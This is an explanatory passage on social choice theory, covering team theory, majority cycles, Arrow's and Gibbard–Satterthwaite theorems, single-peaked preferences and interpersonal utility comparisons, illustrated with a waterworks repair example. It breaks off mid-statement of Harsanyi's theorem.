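# Social choice when agents do not share a common ordering of outcomes

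## What it means for a group to share an ordering of outcomes

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Its modern form dates from 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow published *Social Choice and Individual Values*, and it usually deals with groups whose members want different things. Theories of juries, teams and joint problem-solving mostly assume that the members all want the same result but differ in what they know or in how they search for an answer. People apply both kinds of theory to the same committees, and lately to groups of AI systems, so it is important to know which results depend on the members wanting the same thing.

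A small example carries most of the vocabulary. A pump at a waterworks has failed, and three agents, Ruth, Sam and Tara, must choose among repair plans A, B and C. (An agent is any member of a group that chooses, human or machine.) Each of them has an *ordering*, or ranking: a list of the outcomes from best to worst, ties allowed. An ordering is complete, so it covers every pair of plans, and transitive, so an agent who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Suppose the three orderings are these, best plan first:

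- Ruth: A, B, C
- Sam: B, C, A
- Tara: C, A, B

A *profile* lists all three agents' orderings. Three plans can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible profiles for three agents. The agents have a *common ordering* when they all rank the plans the same way, which happens in only 13 of these profiles.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. If only the order matters, 3, 2 and 1 and 100, 2 and 1 both represent Ruth's preferences. In some theories, the gaps between the numbers also represent strength of preference. The second set would then describe someone who strongly prefers A to the other two outcomes and hardly cares which of those she gets.

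An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into a group ranking or a group choice. "Do whatever Ruth wants" is one such rule. Another is counting first places, which here gives a three-way tie. A third is comparing the plans two at a time by majority vote, which here ranks A over B, B over C and C over A. This pattern is called a majority cycle.

### One profile, two explanations

Nothing in the profile tells anyone why the three disagree. Suppose first that they all want the pump running again as soon as possible. The fault has one of three causes, and the number of days the pump stays out of service depends on both the cause and the plan:

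| Cause | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bent shaft | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Faulty motor | 3 | 5 | 1 |

At first the agents think each cause equally likely. Then each receives a *signal*, a piece of private and imperfect evidence. Ruth's signal points to the bearing, Sam's to the shaft and Tara's to the motor. Each agent now assigns a probability of 60 percent to the cause their signal points to and 20 percent to each of the others. Ruth therefore expects plan A to take 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 days. The same calculation gives 3.0 days for B and 3.8 for C, so she ranks them A, B, C. Sam and Tara do the same with their own signals and get the orderings listed above.

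If the agents now share their signals, and the signals are equally reliable and independent given the cause, the evidence cancels out. Each cause again has a probability of one in three, every plan has an expected 3 days, and all three agents are indifferent among the plans. If a mechanic then opens the pump and finds a bent shaft, all three rank the plans B, C, A. The *common-value assumption* is that every disagreement in a group is like this one, so the members would all want the same choice if they had the same information.

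Now suppose that the mechanic came first. Everybody knows that the shaft is bent, and everybody has the same sheet of figures:

| Plan | Cost | Days out of service | Years to next overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 5 | 6 |
| B | $20,000 | 1 | 3 |
| C | $30,000 | 3 | 12 |

Ruth looks after the budget and cares only about cost. Sam answers the telephone when the water stops and cares only about days out of service. Tara wants the longest life. Their orderings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the same profile as before. Further evidence about the pump will not change these orderings, because nobody is wrong about anything. Economists call this a case of *private values*. If each plan's cost is the same whatever the fault is, Ruth wants plan A under every possible diagnosis. This makes her a *partisan* about the diagnosis, meaning a member who wants the same option whatever the facts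 turn out to be.

The test that separates the two cases is whether the agents would still disagree with full information. It is hard to run, mainly because full information is almost never available. A group can only pool the evidence it has, which is a weaker test. For example, Ruth might have thought the bearing 60 percent likely before any signals came in, because bearings had failed before. After pooling, the three signals still cancel, so she stays at 60 percent and still prefers plan A, while Sam and Tara are indifferent. They still disagree about the plan after sharing every observation, even though all three want exactly the same thing.

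Votes do not help either, since a vote for A looks the same whether it comes from a belief about bearings or a worry about money. Asking Ruth for her reasons may not settle it, because someone who wants the cheap plan to protect her budget has an incentive to argue that the bearing is worn. If the group agrees after a discussion, some members may have learned something while others gave way to a louder colleague.

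An apparent difference in aims can also turn out to be a difference in beliefs. Ruth may dislike plan C because she thinks the extra $20,000 would prevent more outages at another pumping station. In that case she shares Sam's aim, and her concern for cost comes from a belief about how to serve it. It is not obvious how far one has to trace a person's reasons before reaching an aim that doesn't depend on such beliefs.

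The social scientist Scott Page distinguishes *fundamental* preferences, which are over ends, from *instrumental* preferences, which are over means. The agents in the first pump story have the same fundamental preferences but different instrumental ones. According to a review on Steve Denning's website, Page's *The Difference* (2007) argues that disagreement about how to reach an agreed goal can help a group by widening the range of solutions it considers, whereas differences in fundamental preferences will often require compromise. Page's best-known claim, that a diverse group can beat a group of like-minded experts on hard problems, concerns differences in how people represent a problem, sort things into categories, generate solutions and make predictions. A group could differ in all these ways and still have the same fundamental preferences. Page likens problem-solving to climbing a rugged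 landscape. This comparison requires everyone to measure height by the same *value function*, which scores each possible solution.

People with different goals can still get some of the benefit. In an example the review takes from *The Difference*, Gwen and Tess disagree about goals, but Gwen finds a solution, Tess improves on it, and both like the result better than what they had. The waterworks might likewise discover a plan D that costs $9,000, takes half a day and lasts fifteen years, which would please Ruth, Sam and Tara. Until somebody finds such a plan, they still have to choose among A, B and C, and being good at finding new plans does not help them make that choice.

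### Teams

The clearest theory of groups that share an ordering comes from the economist Jacob Marschak, who ran the Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago, from 1943 to 1948. Arrow was on his staff there, so team theory and social choice theory developed close together. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) begins a scientific study of organizations with what he described as a particularly simple form of them. His 1972 book with Roy Radner defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in Levenson 2011, *The Economic Analysis of Teams*).

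In this model, members of a team must share beliefs as well as interests. *Jacob Marschak*, Arrow's (1991) memoir of his former director, describes team members as having the same preferences and prior beliefs but different information and control over different actions. Radner (2018) likewise writes of common interests *and beliefs*. Requiring shared beliefs excludes the Ruth who distrusts bearings, and makes the model much narrower than the everyday word "team" suggests. Many economists use the word more loosely. Levenson quotes one definition that requires only that people's productive inputs be related, which would cover a group whose members oppose each other's goals.

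In symbols, let *s* be the state of the world. Member *i* observes some part of it, η*ᵢ*(*s*), and follows a decision rule δ*ᵢ* that gives an action for each thing the member might observe. The team's problem is to pick the rules δ₁, …, δ*ₙ* that maximize the expected value of

*u*(δ₁(η₁(*s*)), …, δ*ₙ*(η*ₙ*(*s*)), *s*).

All members share the single function *u* in that expression. If each member has a separate function *u₁*, …, *uₙ* instead, the problem becomes a game, in which a rule that is best for one member may be bad for another. Radner places team theory between the theory of a single person deciding under uncertainty and game theory.

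With only one *u*, the interesting questions are all about information, meaning who should observe what and who should tell whom. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) considers several enterprise managers, who each know the conditions of production in their own enterprise, and a resource manager, who has a limited supply of some input to divide among them. It compares four arrangements, from no communication to complete communication. A single exchange, in which the resource manager sends out a price and the enterprises reply with their demands, did exactly as well as having every enterprise report everything it knew to the resource manager. It did worse than complete communication, but the percentage loss shrank towards zero as the number of enterprises grew. The exact results depend on the assumption that production functions are quadratic.

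That is a lot of coordination for very few messages. But Groves and Radner said they were leaving incentives out, and they suggested picturing the managers as computers that an engineer programs to get the most out of the whole system. Real managers might not follow the program. In the model, the decisions that are best for the team do not maximize the profits of the individual enterprises, at least not at any price that is the same for all of them, so a manager who cared about one enterprise's profits would have a reason to depart from the rule. Groves and Radner report that one of them had found ways of defining profit that would lead managers to follow the rule, but these require prices that vary with the quantity delivered, which a true team does not need.

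Pratt and Zeckhauser write that people who fully share interests automatically have an incentive to cooperate, and that only the limits and costs of passing information hinder them. But Groves noted that employees in actual organizations may well pursue goals quite different from the organization's, particularly where its leaders cannot monitor them. Firms try to reduce this difference with pay. Levenson describes a study of service technicians at Xerox in which teamwork with group rewards and individual work with individual rewards both outperformed mixtures of the two. A shared bonus probably helps to align people, but it does not make their orderings identical, since each technician can want the bonus and still prefer that somebody else take the night call.

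The same distinction applies in multi-agent machine learning. Agents that learn from one team reward share an objective by construction, while agents that learn from separate rewards can have goals that range from fully compatible to directly opposed. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) trained language models in roles such as planner, writer and reviewer on one joint reward. When they used only local rewards instead, the writing score fell from 98.7 to 94.0 percent and the average number of turns rose from 8.3 to 12.1.

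### Degrees of sharing

Most groups are neither teams nor collections of enemies, and it helps to be specific about what their members have in common.

The most that members of a group can share, in terms of rankings, is the same full ordering, but people who share one can still disagree about risky choices. Suppose that Ruth and Sam both rank the plans A, B, C, but Ruth's utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0 while Sam's are 1, 0.1 and 0. If they are offered a choice between B for certain and a coin toss that yields A or C, Ruth takes B and Sam takes the toss, because the toss is worth 0.5 to each of them. Marschak and Radner's team avoids this disagreement because its members share the payoff function itself, which includes strengths of preference as well as the ranking.

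The members of a group may instead agree only on which outcome is best. If all three agents rank C first but disagree about whether A or B comes next, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice as long as C is available. If the supplier runs out of parts for C, they have to resolve it. The lower ranks also matter to a group that improves its plan step by step, because members may disagree about whether a particular change is an improvement even when they agree on the best final outcome.

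Members can also disagree about the best outcome and yet have orderings that share a structure. The plans can be placed on a line by cost, with A the cheapest and C the most expensive. A profile is *single-peaked* if the options can be placed on one line so that each agent likes them less and less moving away from that agent's favourite in either direction. With the line A–B–C, agents may hold any of four strict orderings (A, B, C; B, A, C; B, C, A; or C, B, A), but not the two that put B last. In general, a line of *m* options allows 2^(*m*−1) of the *m*! strict orderings, so with five options it allows 16 out of 120.

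The waterworks profile fails this condition. Tara puts B last, Sam puts A last and Ruth puts C last, so no plan can go in the middle. If Tara changed her ordering to C, B, A, all three agents would fit on the line by cost, and the majority cycle would disappear, although they would still have three different favourites.

In *Diversity of Preferences*, slides for a talk in Toulouse, Endriss (2015) described restrictions such as a shared line as often too restrictive. He also noted that, with many voters, about a quarter of all five-option profiles contain cycles, but that cycles play almost no role in profiles taken from real life. Real preferences therefore seem to have some common structure, even when it is looser than a single line.

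At the far end, two agents have directly opposed orderings, where one agent's list is the reverse of the other's. Any switch between two existing plans that pleases one agent displeases the other. Three agents cannot all be directly opposed to one another, because if Ruth's and Tara's orderings are both the reverse of Sam's, then Ruth and Tara have the same ordering. Directly opposed orderings can still share a structure. An agent who ranks the plans A, B, C and an opponent who ranks them C, B, A both fit on the line by cost, and both put B in the middle.

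## Theorems on combining rankings that differ

### The majority cycle

Suppose the waterworks agents have all the facts and still rank the plans as before: Ruth A, B, C; Sam B, C, A; and Tara C, A, B. Ruth and Tara prefer A to B, Ruth and Sam prefer B to C, and Sam and Tara prefer C to A. Whichever plan the group adopts, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this paradox in 1785.

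The agents might try to settle the matter with two votes, the first between two of the plans and the second between the winner and the plan left out. The result depends on the order:

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B: A wins | A against C | C |
| B against C: B wins | B against A | A |
| C against A: C wins | C against B | B |

The plan left out of the first vote always wins. If Ruth sets the agenda, she can get her favourite, plan A, by putting B against C first, and Sam or Tara could get their favourites in the same way. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the winner, even though everybody votes honestly and every majority is genuine.

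Agents who look ahead would vote differently. In the first row, Ruth can see that if A wins the first vote, it will lose to C, her last choice, while B would beat C. She does better to vote for B in the first vote, and B then wins both votes. If all three agents reason like this, the winners under the orders in the table are B, C and A instead of C, A and B. Whoever sets the order can still pick the winner, but needs a different order.

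### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one aggregation rule, and Condorcet and his successors mostly studied such rules one at a time. Arrow instead wrote down properties that people might want a rule to have and asked which rules have them all.

*x* R*ᵢ* *y* means that agent *i* likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and *x* P*ᵢ* *y* means that *i* strictly prefers *x*. A rule *f* turns the profile (R₁, …, R*ₙ*) into a group relation R, and P is the strict part of R. The conditions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

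| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any orderings the agents might have | *f* gives a result for every list (R₁, …, R*ₙ*) of orderings |
| Group ordering | The result is an ordering, never a cycle | R is complete and transitive |
| Pareto condition | If everybody prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group | If *x* P*ᵢ* *y* for every *i*, then *x* P *y* |
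| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how the agents rank those two | If R*ᵢ* and R*ᵢ*\* agree on *x* and *y* for every *i*, then R and R\* agree on *x* and *y* |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail | There is no agent *d* such that *x* P*_d* *y* implies *x* P *y* for all *x*, *y* and all profiles |

Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three options and a finite number of agents (two or more), no rule satisfies all five conditions.

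Arrow wanted an unrestricted domain because people often have to choose a rule before they know anyone's preferences. He defended the group ordering condition partly by arguing that a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it, as it does in the table of votes above.

Independence is harder to defend. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would require the group's ranking of Gore and Bush to stay the same however voters ranked Nader. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that Nader was on the ballot, so he was not irrelevant in the ordinary sense. One argument for independence is that rules that violate it tend to reward dishonest voting, a problem that Arrow's own presentation left out.

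### Checking every rule for three agents

*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) proves Arrow's theorem for three agents, three options and no ties by going through the rules one by one. A rule assigns a group ordering to each of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles, so there are more than 10¹⁶⁸ rules, but the Pareto condition and independence cut that number to eight.

If all three agents agree about two plans, the Pareto condition decides between them. Otherwise one agent stands alone against the other two, and the rule must favour either the lone agent or the pair. For each agent, this choice must be the same for every pair of plans. Suppose that Ruth alone prefers A to B and that the group follows her. If everybody also prefers B to C, the group ranks A above B and B above C, so it must rank A above C, even if Ruth is the only one who prefers A to C. By independence, the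 group then ranks A above C whenever Ruth alone does. Similar steps extend the result to the remaining pairs. A rule is therefore determined by whether Ruth, Sam and Tara each win when alone, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations.

| Who wins when alone | What the rule amounts to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (1 rule) | Majority rule | Cycle on the waterworks profile |
| Everybody (1 rule) | Minority rule | Cycle on the same profile, in reverse |
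| Exactly one agent (3 rules) | That agent's dictatorship | Always an ordering |
| Exactly two agents (3 rules) | The group contradicts the third agent unless all three agree | Cycle on another profile |

For the last row, suppose the group always goes against Ruth unless everyone agrees. Let Ruth rank the plans A, C, B, while Sam ranks them A, B, C and Tara ranks them C, A, B. Everybody prefers A to B, so the group does too. Ruth prefers C to B and Sam disagrees, so the group puts B above C. Ruth prefers A to C and Tara disagrees, so the group puts C above A, which completes a cycle from A to B to C and back to A. This rules out the last row and leaves only the three dictatorships.

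The number of rules to check rises to 128 with four agents, 32,768 with five and more than two billion with six, so larger groups need a general argument.

### A proof for any number of agents

The first proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) is probably the shortest. It starts with any rule that satisfies the first four conditions and shows that some agent is a dictator.

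*Step 1.* Suppose that every agent puts plan B either at the very top or at the very bottom. Then the group must also put B at the very top or very bottom, even if the agents are evenly split. Otherwise there would be two other plans, A and C, such that the group ranked A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Suppose every agent who has C below A now moves it above A, leaving B where it is. Because B is at one end of everybody's list, nobody's ranking of A against B or of B against C has changed. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so it ranks A at least as high as C. But everybody now prefers C to A, so by the Pareto condition the group must prefer C to A, which is a contradiction.

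*Step 2.* Start with a profile in which everybody puts B last. By the Pareto condition, the group also puts B last. Now let the agents move B from the bottom of their lists to the top, one agent at a time. Once they have all done so, B is at the top of the group's list. By Step 1, B is never in between, so at some point a single agent's change moves it from the bottom of the group's list to the top. Call this agent the *pivotal* agent, the profile just before the change Profile 1, and the one just after it Profile 2.

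*Step 3.* The pivotal agent is a dictator over any pair that does not include B, such as A and C. Suppose that, starting from Profile 2, the pivotal agent moves A above B, so that the agent's order is A, B, C. Suppose also that the other agents rank A and C however they like but leave B where it is.

- On A against B, everyone's ranking is now the same as in Profile 1, where B was at the bottom of the group's list. So the group puts A above B.
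- On B against C, everyone's ranking is the same as in Profile 2, where B was at the top. So the group puts B above C.

The group therefore ranks A above C. This holds however the other agents rank A and C, so by independence the group ranks A above C whenever the pivotal agent does.

*Step 4.* The pairs that include B remain, such as A and B. Repeating the first three steps with C as the plan that moves shows that some agent is a dictator over every pair without C, and therefore over A and B. But the agent from Step 2 changed the group's ranking of A and B by moving from Profile 1 to Profile 2, which only a dictator over that pair could do. So the two agents are the same, and that agent is a dictator over every pair.

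### What happens when the orderings agree

The proof requires differing orderings in two steps. In Step 2, some agents rank B at the top while others rank it at the bottom. In Step 3, the pivotal agent may be the only one who prefers A to C. The term "dictator" is meaningful only because the group follows that agent even then.

If the agents always have a common ordering, no agent can move B up unless the others do too, so there is no pivotal agent. The Pareto condition then settles every comparison on which anyone has a preference. If Ruth prefers A to B, so do Sam and Tara, and the group must prefer A as well. If all three are indifferent, the group can declare a tie without disappointing anybody. The group ordering is therefore the common ordering, which is why Marschak and Radner's theory of teams needs no aggregation rule and deals mainly with information.

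Strictly speaking, this harmonious group violates the non-dictatorship condition. The group's ranking always agrees with Ruth's, so she is a dictator by Arrow's definition, and so are Sam and Tara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and adopts the preferences of whoever is nearest to him. He is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows other people. The condition matches the ordinary meaning of dictatorship only if the agents can disagree.

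Majority voting can work without full agreement. If two of the three agents share a strict ordering in every profile, the majority ranking is that ordering. No agent is a dictator if each loses a vote to the other two in at least one profile.

Arrow proved that every rule satisfying the other conditions fails on at least one profile, but the proof gives no estimate of how often a group will meet such a profile. When three agents rank three options without ties, majority voting produces a cycle on 12 of the 216 profiles, or about 5.6 percent. Cycles would occur this often if every profile were equally likely, but there is no particular reason to expect that of a real committee. Estimating how often cycles occur in practice requires election records.

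Weakening Arrow's conditions a little does not help much. One option is to require transitivity only of the group's strict preferences, so that the group can be indifferent between A and B and between B and C while still preferring A to C. Some rules without a dictator then meet Arrow's other conditions. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that all of them create an oligarchy of two or more agents (an oligarchy of one would be a dictator). The group prefers A to B whenever every member of the oligarchy does, and it cannot prefer A to B if any member prefers B to A.

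### Gaining by misreporting a ranking

Arrow's theorem takes the agents' orderings as given, but a real group has to ask its members for them, and they may not answer truthfully. This is usually called *manipulation*. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* describes the word as a purely technical term for misreporting one's preferences for strategic reasons.

The main result here is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Let *f* be a rule that picks exactly one winner from every profile, with no ordering excluded and no use of chance, and suppose that at least three different options each win in some profile. Then at least one of two things is true:

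- One agent is a dictator, in the sense that the winner is always an option which that agent ranks at least as high as every other possible winner.
- Somebody can manipulate the rule. That is, there is a profile (R₁, …, R*ₙ*), an agent *i* and a false ordering R*ᵢ*′ such that agent *i*, whose true ordering is R*ᵢ*, strictly prefers *f*(R₁, …, R*ᵢ*′, …, R*ₙ*) to *f*(R₁, …, R*ᵢ*, …, R*ₙ*).

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this from a more general theorem about *game forms*, which are games with rules and outcomes but no utilities attached to the outcomes. He proved that only a trivial game form gives every player a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other players do) for all the utilities the players might have. The difficulty therefore also arises in procedures that don't use ranked ballots.

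The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the theorem independently, and the title of his discussion paper *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974) refers to its link with Arrow. Roughly, if nobody can manipulate a rule and any option can win under it, we can use the rule to build group rankings. To rank A against B, we move both to the top of everyone's list without changing which of the two each agent prefers, and the one the rule picks ranks higher. These group rankings satisfy Arrow's first four conditions, so there must be a dictator.

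The Borda count, which scores each option by how often agents rank it above the others, illustrates manipulation well. It also appears in the theory of how developers train AI systems on human comparisons. Suppose the waterworks agents have new preferences and a supplier has added a poor plan, D. Ruth's true ranking is A, B, C, D, while Sam and Tara both rank the plans B, A, C, D. A first place is worth 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and a last 0.

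| Reports | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | B |
| Ruth reports A, C, D, B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Sam also reports B, C, D, A | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Tara also reports B, C, D, A | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | B and C tie |

Ruth gets A, which she prefers to B, by pretending that B is the worst plan. This also shows how the Borda count breaks independence, since the group's ranking of A against B has changed although nobody has changed their own ranking of the two. If Sam sees what Ruth is doing, he can restore B by burying A in return. If Tara does the same, plan C ties for first, although all three agents honestly think it worse than both A and B.

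Borda reportedly answered this kind of objection by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people. Two medieval advocates of the method, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

Like Arrow's theorem, this one shows that trouble is possible, but not how often it will arise. To gain by lying, Ruth has to know that the contest between A and B is close and that Sam and Tara will not retaliate. There are also ways around the theorem's assumptions. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. With more options, a group can draw one agent's ballot at random and adopt that agent's first choice. Everybody then does best to name their real favourite, though few groups would want to decide important matters this way.

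A common ordering also removes most of the incentive to lie. If all three agents rank the plans A, B, C and report this ranking honestly, any sensible rule picks A, and nobody can get a better outcome by lying. Honesty may still not be a dominant strategy. If Sam and Tara filled in their ballots incorrectly, Ruth might get plan A chosen by exaggerating her dislike of its closest rival, but she would be doing so for the whole group's benefit.

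### Five agents on a line

In many groups between these extremes, members want different things, but their preferences have enough in common for majority voting to work. The best-known case is the single-peaked profile, in which the options can be placed on one line so that each agent likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the profile is single-peaked and the number of agents is odd, majority voting produces an ordering with the median agent's favourite at the top.

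Suppose that the waterworks must decide how many reserve pumps to buy. Two more agents, Uma and Victor, have joined the group, and the five favourites are:

| Ruth | Uma | Tara | Sam | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Tara is the median agent, because two agents want fewer pumps than she does and two want more. In a vote between her favourite, 3, and any smaller number, Tara, Sam and Victor vote for 3. Sam and Victor want more than 3 pumps, so the smaller number is even further below what they want. Against any larger number, Ruth, Uma and Tara vote for 3. So 3 beats every rival, and we can work this out without knowing how much Victor would dislike buying only one pump.

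Choosing the median also gives agents no reason to misreport their favourites. Suppose each agent reports a favourite and the group buys the middle number. Sam wants 5 pumps, but if he reports 9, or even 90, the middle number is still 3. He can change the result only by reporting a number below 3, which would give him fewer pumps when he wants more. The same reasoning applies to everyone whose favourite is above or below Tara's, and Tara already gets the number she wants.

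With averaging, by contrast, an agent can gain by misreporting. If everyone reports honestly, the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 9) ÷ 5 = 4. If Sam reports 10 instead of his true favourite, 5, the average rises to 5 and he gets the outcome he wants.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin extended this idea by adding fixed ballots, which he called phantom voters, to the real ones before taking the median. If Victor leaves, the favourites are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and there is no single middle number. Adding a phantom at 0 makes the median 2, while a phantom at 9 makes it 3. The agents still have no reason to lie, because nothing they report can move the phantom. With all five agents present and four phantoms at 0, the rule always picks the lowest favourite, here Ruth's. Moulin used phantoms to describe a class of rules that nobody can manipulate, so even on a line the group has to decide which of these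 rules it wants.

An even number of agents can cause a smaller difficulty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one agent ranks three options C, A, B and the other ranks them B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked on the line B–C–A. The vote ties between A and B and between B and C, but both agents prefer C to A. The ties are not transitive, so the result is not an ordering. Adding a phantom voter also solves this problem.

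Single-peaked profiles tend to arise when everyone cares about the same feature of the options, such as cost or size, even if they disagree about how much of it they want. The agents therefore agree on how to arrange the options along a line but disagree about which position is best. This agreement is much weaker than a common ordering, but it is enough for majority voting to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, provided that no single agent is always the median. As Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, majority voting produces a cycle on the original waterworks profile, so Black's result gives a second proof that the profile is not single-peaked.

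Economists later found the exact conditions under which majority voting is consistent. These are looser than single-peakedness, but in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) describes even these as quite demanding and easy to violate in practice.

### Two questions at once

The median result depends on the outcomes lying along a single line. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tara must choose both a number of reserve pumps and a number of inspections per month. Ruth's favourite package is 1 pump and 1 inspection, written (1, 1). Sam's is (5, 2) and Tara's is (3, 6). Each agent prefers packages closer to their favourite, measured by straight-line distance on a graph.

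The obvious compromise is to take the median on each question, which gives 3 pumps and 2 inspections. Call this package A, and compare it with B, which is (4, 2), and C, which is (4, 3). The distances from each agent's favourite are:

| Agent | A (3, 2) | B (4, 2) | C (4, 3) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | A, B, C |
| Sam | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | B, C, A |
| Tara | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 | C, A, B |

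This is the majority cycle again. Each agent has ordinary preferences, single-peaked on pumps and on inspections, but the package of medians loses to C because Sam and Tara would both accept one more pump in exchange for one more inspection, or the reverse.

The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that the exceptions require a precise arrangement of favourites. With an odd number of agents, a package that no majority wants to change generally has to be one agent's favourite, with the others' favourites paired on exactly opposite sides of it. For three agents who prefer packages closer to their favourites, the three favourites must lie on a straight line. If Sam's favourite moves slightly off that line, every package loses a majority vote to some other package.

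Majority votes can then lead a long way. Starting from C, which is (4, 3), suppose that someone proposes these changes in turn:

- (1, 4) beats (4, 3), with the votes of Ruth and Tara.
- (5, 6) beats (1, 4), with the votes of Sam and Tara.
- (7, 0) beats (5, 6), with the votes of Ruth and Sam.

The group now has seven reserve pumps and no inspections. All three agents think this is worse than the package they started with, although a majority approved every step. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that, under broad conditions, when no stable package exists, a suitable series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other. Sen cites a 1979 paper by McKelvey and a 1983 paper by Norman Schofield on how widespread this kind of inconsistency could be.

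Majority rule works particularly badly for dividing money. Suppose the three agents have $12,000 to share and each wants as much as possible. An equal split gives them $4,000 each, but Ruth and Sam can outvote Tara and take $6,000 each. Tara can then offer Ruth $7,000 and keep $5,000, leaving Sam with nothing. Whatever the division, at least one agent has some money, and the other two can vote to take it and split it, so no division is stable. Sen makes the same point with the division of a cake, and says that majority rule in such cases will tend to be "thoroughly inconsistent". He contrasts this with national outrage over a preventable famine, where voters may largely agree.

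McKelvey's result describes which proposals a majority would pass if somebody made them. A group can avoid this wandering by limiting what people may propose. If the waterworks votes on pumps and inspections separately, it settles on 3 pumps and 2 inspections. The agents also have no reason to lie about their favourites when, as here, the best number of pumps does not depend on the number of inspections. But the group gives up package C, which two of its three members would have preferred. The stability comes from the procedure, so whoever decides how to divide the questions has some of the power that the agenda-setter had in the original cycle.

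### Strength of preference

All these results use only the order in which each member ranks the options. If Ruth barely prefers A to B while Sam would be devastated by A, the ballots do not show it. Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, a view common among economists since the 1930s. Lionel Robbins had argued that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

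Sen replied that this exclusion is what produces the impossibility. Suppose that the agents have these utilities for the original repair plans:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Tara | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 11 |

The orderings are the same as in the cycle, but B now stands out because Ruth likes it almost as much as her favourite. The total ranks the plans consistently, and a theorem by John Harsanyi provides an argument from choices under risk for using such totals.

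But before adding the numbers, the group needs to know how a unit of Tara's utility compares with a unit of Ruth's. If we multiply all of Tara's utilities by 10, they still describe exactly the same preferences, including how she would choose among gambles, but the totals become 20, 19 and 101, and C wins. Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility unless we can also make comparisons between people.

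Comparisons between people help even without any measure of how strong their preferences are. Suppose plan A is hardest on Sam, B on Tara and C on Ruth, and each ranks that plan last. If the group can judge that Sam would be better off under A than Tara under B or Ruth under C, it can choose A on the principle of protecting whoever would be worst off. This requires only a ranking of the agents' situations, without numbers. Sen reports that such comparisons of levels of well-being make it possible to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, though only a fairly small class of rules does so.

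Sen thinks that rough comparisons between people are often possible and often sufficient. One can be confident, for example, that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without an exact scale for everyone's feelings. Sen also argues that a group could compare incomes or opportunities instead of feelings, since people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to be content with very little.

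Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, is less satisfied with this solution. He finds that even if one can compare both levels and differences of utility, the available rules must exclude a range of questions about distribution.

The group can also ask agents for grades such as "good" or "poor". Ranking plans by their median grade satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions restated for grades. Arrow accepted late in life that his framework had left this possibility out. But the agents need to mean the same thing by the grades. If Ruth's "good" might be Tara's "excellent", the method again requires a comparison between people, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

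None of this gives the agents a reason to be truthful. Gibbard's result about game forms applies to grades and utilities as much as to rankings. If the waterworks adds up reported utilities, Tara can get plan C by claiming it is worth 100 to her, and Ruth and Sam can respond with larger numbers. A scale from 0 to 10 stops the numbers from growing, but Sam could still gain in a close contest by giving his second choice a 0.

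## Theorems on combining strength of preference and belief

A group that knows how strongly its members prefer each option must still decide how to combine those strengths. It could add them, multiply them, or consider only the member who does worst. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) argues for adding them, starting from how the members and the group choose among gambles.

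### Harsanyi's theorem

Let U*ᵢ*(*x*) be member *i*'s utility from outcome *x*, and let W(*x*) be the group's utility. A *lottery* is a gamble over outcomes whose probabilities everybody accepts. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each member ranks lotteries by the expected value of their own utility.
- The group ranks lotteries by the expected value of W.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

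It follows that there are weights *w*₁, …, *wₙ* and a constant *c* such that, for every outcome *x*,

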